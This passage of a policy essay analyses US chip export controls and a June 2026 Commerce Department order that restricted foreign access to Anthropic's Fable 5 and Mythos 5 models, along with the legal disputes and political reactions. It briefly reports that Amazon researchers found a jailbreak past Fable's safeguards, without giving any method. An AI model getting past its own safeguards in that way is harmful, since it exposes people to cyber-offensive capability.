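That reliance is riskier than it looks, because rules about foreigners often require checks on everyone. An exporter of advanced chips has to know where its customer is and where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so even a firm in Singapore has to show that it has no Chinese connection. Greenberg Traurig advises sellers to trace ownership before they ship anything.

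The diffusion rule would have brought such checks into American data centres. It warned cloud companies that helping a foreign-owned customer train a very large model could make them party to an illegal export. Faegre Drinker explains that this guidance was aimed at providers in the United States serving American subsidiaries of foreign companies, so it could apply even when the chips, the customer and the training were all in the country. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would mean asking every customer whether they were foreign.

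Location checks raise a similar concern. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that technology built into chips to enforce export rules would let governments monitor computing or shut it down, and that officials tend to find new uses for such powers. Vipra mainly objects to American dominance, not regulation, but a libertarian could make the same argument.

The Chip Security Act now before Congress is milder. It would track exported chips without requiring a way to switch them off, and it might accept inspections instead of new hardware. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute's old point about encryption still applies. If one design is cheaper than two, Nvidia may put the tracking feature in every chip, including those it sells to Americans. This isn't certain, because Nvidia made separate, slower chips for China after 2022. But American customers would have refused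 to buy chips with the slower connection, so a tracking feature is probably cheaper to include everywhere.

These checks are a drawback for people who want the government to leave computing alone, but so far they differ from the rules that opponents of AI regulation fight hardest. An American developer may have to disclose its owners to a cloud company, but it doesn't have to show anyone its model.

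### What each claim rules out

The claim that AI is protected speech doesn't conflict with current controls on chips or chipmaking tools. Lithography machines are even further from expression than chips are, since their buyers use them to make chips that may never run a model. The claim would conflict with a requirement to get a licence before publishing open weights, and possibly with a cap on how much compute American developers may use. It also gives supporters of chip controls a reason to be careful about setting conditions on what buyers do with their software. The government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised the speech question much more directly than any chip rule has.

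If calling AI "ordinary" software means that, like a computer, it has countless uses and most of them are harmless, then it is reasonable to punish misuse at home and restrict sales to buyers whom American courts can't punish. The United States treated computers this way. Controls on chipmaking tools are a little harder to reconcile with the principle "regulate harms, not development," because they limit who can make chips. But that principle applies to American developers, and none of its proponents has promised to help Chinese developers.

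If calling AI "ordinary software" means that it is no more dangerous than a spreadsheet and that talk of serious harm is speculative, the claim conflicts with chip controls. Nvidia's data-centre chips are valuable almost entirely because of AI, so a government that didn't expect AI to make much difference to China's army, spies or economy would have no good reason to block billions of dollars in sales. The claim conflicts less with controls on chipmaking tools, because those tools also make processors for radar, missiles and code-breaking, which were worth keeping from a rival long before people worried about AI.

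## What happened when export controls were applied to an American AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It dropped the requirement 18 days later. Until then, the law that restricts Nvidia's sales to China also kept Americans from using the models. People who support using that law for chips but oppose regulating AI developers then had a reason to say whether it should apply to models too.

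### From launch to withdrawal

Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave an early version only to selected partners in April. Three days before the order, it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

Developers had little warning of a licensing requirement. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order inviting them to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials had until July to set up the programme, as Dean Ball points out in *Leviathan Waking* (2026), an essay on his site Hyperdimensional. Trump had also stated that nothing in that part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

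Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks gave the administration's account in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks was no longer Trump's AI adviser but still helped lead the president's science and technology council. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

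Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said the government had offered only verbal evidence and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It warned that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The restrictions covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

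Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos again, but Fable remained unavailable.

He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write that, in return, Anthropic added a safeguard against the reported jailbreak and gave designated government partners expanded early access to both models. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

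### Whether the government had the power

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the same tool BIS had used to stop Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The department had never sent one that restricted every foreign national.

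The letter cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks Mythos's reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry. But a risk involving Russian intelligence doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a bank employee in London.

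The department may also have skipped a required step. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. One of them was Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether officials had tested comparable models against the same standard. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

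A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal basis "plausible" but says it depends on what the government was controlling. The model's weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But customers never receive the weights, because they send questions over the internet to a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore apply to some of Anthropic's foreign staff but not to its ordinary users.

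The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help make.

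The broadest theory is that access itself is an export. This conflicts with three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it. Even the November 2026 rule on rented computing requires licenses for chip shipments rather than for rentals.

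The government's best reply is that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

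The First Amendment objection is less certain. EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that people need tools like Fable to express themselves, and that restricting access raises the same speech concerns. But the earlier cases involved a person publishing source code that others could read, while Anthropic was selling access to a model whose weights it keeps secret. Neither the precedents nor the exclusion for published software clearly applies. Ball thought the government probably had the authority and that free-speech protections would probably not be an obstacle.

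Courts have not settled these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its legal powers, which is one of the few claims the 2018 act allows. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

### Critics of chip controls

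Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson responded within two days in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control. Thierer has criticized chip controls, but Chilson's view of them isn't established. The title refers to a proposal by Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, to license frontier models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Thierer and Chilson had opposed the proposal, and the administration had backed away from it.

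They thought the June order was worse because it was unpredictable. An approval process is slow, but a company can plan around it. They compared the order to the FDA telling everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason. They expected AI companies to delay new models if officials could withdraw one at any time. They also accused the administration of "treating AI like a weapon", although the earlier Action Plan had treated it as a useful general-purpose technology.

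As a remedy, they asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian control. The request is notable because both have spent years arguing against AI regulation, but they did not say what the law would require of developers. They still rejected licensing before release and worried that Anthropic would propose it as a replacement for the order. They may mainly want Congress to limit what officials can do to developers.

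Kevin Frazier made a similar argument for the Cato Institute, which also criticizes chip controls. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), he objected that the government had not announced the rule, had given developers no chance to adjust, and had doubtful authority. He wrote that if officials really believed such abilities were too dangerous for foreigners, they should restrict other companies' models as well. He too wanted Congress to pass a framework for governing AI.

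*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, gives the clearest reason for treating models differently from chips. It argues that export controls work only "where physical chokepoints exist". Inspectors can look for a chip by its serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. A company offering an online model may know a customer only by an email address, and the customer can disguise their location with cheap software and forward the model's answers to anyone. Sastry and colleagues had made the same practical case for controlling hardware two years earlier. But the argument depends on what the government can enforce, so it would be much weaker if AI companies began checking every customer's passport.

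Unlike Thierer, David Sacks defended the order, though both had argued against restricting chip sales. He argued that Fable without its safeguards would give people Mythos's abilities as a cyberweapon. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as dangerous and asked for regulation, and he expected the government to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem.

Sacks's position is nearly the opposite of that of people who oppose AI regulation but support chip controls. He wanted Chinese companies to buy American chips, but accepted a licence requirement that cut off British users of an American model. He could argue that selling chips to China makes it more dependent on the United States, while a broken safeguard immediately helps any criminal or spy. That view would be coherent if he had applied it consistently, but Ball recalls that Sacks had earlier compared Anthropic's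 warnings to the boy who cried wolf and praised OpenAI for widely releasing GPT-5.5, which he considered about as capable as Mythos.

Marc Andreessen's view is harder to establish. Ball says Andreessen called a Biden-era requirement to tell the government about safety practices an existential threat to American AI, but described the June order as "based", internet slang for something admirable. Ball asked him publicly whether he supported "export controls on neural network parameters or not" and did not get a clear answer. Coinlive describes a later post by Andreessen as treating AI regulation ironically and reaching no single conclusion. Andreessen's firm had not taken a position on chip controls in its 2025 proposals, so it is hard to tell from his reaction how he would reconcile the two policies.

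### Supporters of export controls

Ball, who had asked Congress for tighter controls on chipmaking tools, called the order "simply cartoonish". *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes his complaint that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China wanted to keep Britain from using the best American models. He objected to the government's choice of which countries to restrict, and did not argue that export controls are suitable for chips but not for models.

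In *Leviathan Waking*, he went further towards accepting government control of models. He had already concluded that Trump's voluntary programme amounted to licensing, and he now told frontier developers that they needed the government's explicit approval before releasing a model. "I can't pretend to be mad about this," he wrote. He thought a model like Mythos affected the authority of the state, so no company could expect to keep politics out of it.

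Ball wanted Congress to write a law that would restrain both companies and officials. The FDA, for example, has to explain a refusal in writing, on grounds set by Congress, and a company can appeal all the way to the courts. For AI, Ball preferred a different system, in which elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept and competing private bodies under public supervision would make technical judgments, such as how serious a jailbreak is. This is still AI regulation, though lighter than government licensing.

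Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports strict chip controls, accepted model controls more directly. He called "targeted export controls on model access" prudent, but said that restricting every country without warning was highly questionable and that including foreigners inside the United States was absurd. He distinguishes between adversaries and everyone else for both chips and models. His views are evidence of what supporters of chip controls think, but he isn't known as an opponent of AI regulation.

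In 2025, the Trump administration had most clearly combined opposition to AI regulation with support for chip export controls, and in June 2026 it used export controls on a model. Its Action Plan had left decisions about releasing models to developers. Officials cited the danger of this particular jailbreak but never publicly explained what else had changed. OpenAI, which had also held both positions in 2025, agreed to a government request in late June to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and give it first to a small group of vetted partners. It called this a "short-term step", so its cooperation doesn't show that it accepts government control over releases as a lasting policy.

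News coverage included little comment from the Republican sponsors of chip bills. *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), based on about a dozen interviews, doesn't quote Jim Banks, Tom Cotton or Pete Ricketts. Neither does CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026), though they may have spoken elsewhere. S&P Global reports that Bill Huizenga, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, pressed Kessler at the July House hearing on why BIS had not acted on risks in areas such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. It reports no question from him about Anthropic.

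Other Republicans were cautious. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign to stop states regulating AI, said he had only seen press reports. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI's hacking abilities as a security issue but should not deprive American defenders of the best tools. Todd Young of Indiana said the government couldn't just trust private companies when the risk "could conceivably be catastrophic". He was open to a system for reviewing new models, which is close to openly accepting domestic regulation as an exception for catastrophic risks.

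A person's view of chip controls was therefore a poor predictor of their reaction to the order. Thierer criticized the controls and Ball supported the related ones on tools, yet both condemned the order and asked for a law. Sacks, who had fought the main chip bill, defended the order. Nobody quoted here who both opposed AI regulation and backed chip controls argued that restricting chips is acceptable but restricting models is not. R Street came closest to that argument, but it was already sceptical of chip controls.

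### A foreign-trade rule that changed an American product

The order fits none of the usual reasons for chip controls well. Keeping technology from China's army required restricting only China and perhaps a few other countries. Preserving America's lead didn't require taking the model away from allies, and locking out Anthropic's foreign researchers could have slowed the company down. Fear of catastrophic capabilities explains more, since a dangerous model is dangerous in many countries, but the written order still let American criminals use Fable, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

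The conditions for ending the order fit the last reason better. Anthropic regained permission by changing what the model would do for everyone and promising to cooperate on future models, not by proving that its customers were American. When Fable returned, even a programmer in Ohio would get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, if their request triggered the new safeguard.

This makes it harder to defend chip controls by saying that export law deals only with hostile foreigners. Chip controls can usually separate a buyer in Shanghai from one in Ohio, but the June order could not separate foreign users from American ones. As a result, the government ended up negotiating the safety features of a product sold at home. Opponents of domestic AI regulation have a reason to fear export law being used this way, even if they don't object to denying chips to China.

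### Misuse of a sound power, or a flaw in it

McGuire blamed the department's judgment rather than export controls themselves. He said it was sending powerful chips to China while stopping American companies from releasing their own models, and that BIS should find people who could run a competent strategy. Much of the evidence supports him. The department published no criteria and gave the industry no warning, and by all accounts the order was far broader than the reported danger required. BIS also had a better option, as Mayer Brown suggests. It could have identified the technical abilities that worried it and published a control covering any model that had them.

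But even a narrow control would have been hard to enforce. To keep only Chinese users away from Fable, Anthropic would still have needed to know who its customers were, and a determined buyer could have used an American intermediary. McGuire's approach would work best for the model's weights and for large business customers, and much less well for a consumer product that anyone can sign up for with an email address.

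Better officials might not be enough, either. The government could act so abruptly because export law lets it impose a requirement by private letter, without consulting other departments or facing ordinary court review. Supporters of chip controls value those features because they let BIS stop a sale before the chips leave. The chip bills now before Congress would make it harder for a president to approve sales to China but, as their sponsors and reporters describe them, not to restrict an American model. Someone who calls the June order a misuse has good reason to want limits on the power as well as different officials.

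The government's dispute with Anthropic makes these events harder to interpret. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled the Pentagon's label unlawful and criticized the "empty invocation of national security" to punish a critic, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling concerned a different department's decision, but it makes retaliation a more plausible explanation for the June export order.

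There is evidence against that explanation too. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government lifted the controls within three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though it had no comparable quarrel with that company. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. The government hasn't published that assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about security and how much about Anthropic.

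Because of the quarrel, some reactions to the order are better evidence than others. Thierer and Chilson accused Anthropic of stirring up panic about AI, and Thierer said many people would be tempted to enjoy its trouble. They condemned the order anyway, which is good evidence that they hold their principle sincerely. A Republican senator's silence is much harder to interpret, because it could reflect acceptance of model controls, dislike of Anthropic, loyalty to Trump or the lack of a briefing. Reactions to a similar order against a company on good terms with the White House would be a better test.

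Such an order remains possible. In July Kessler warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the voluntary process. The November 2026 rule removed model weights from the control list, but BIS can still send a letter like Lutnick's about any item covered by its regulations, even one that isn't on the list.
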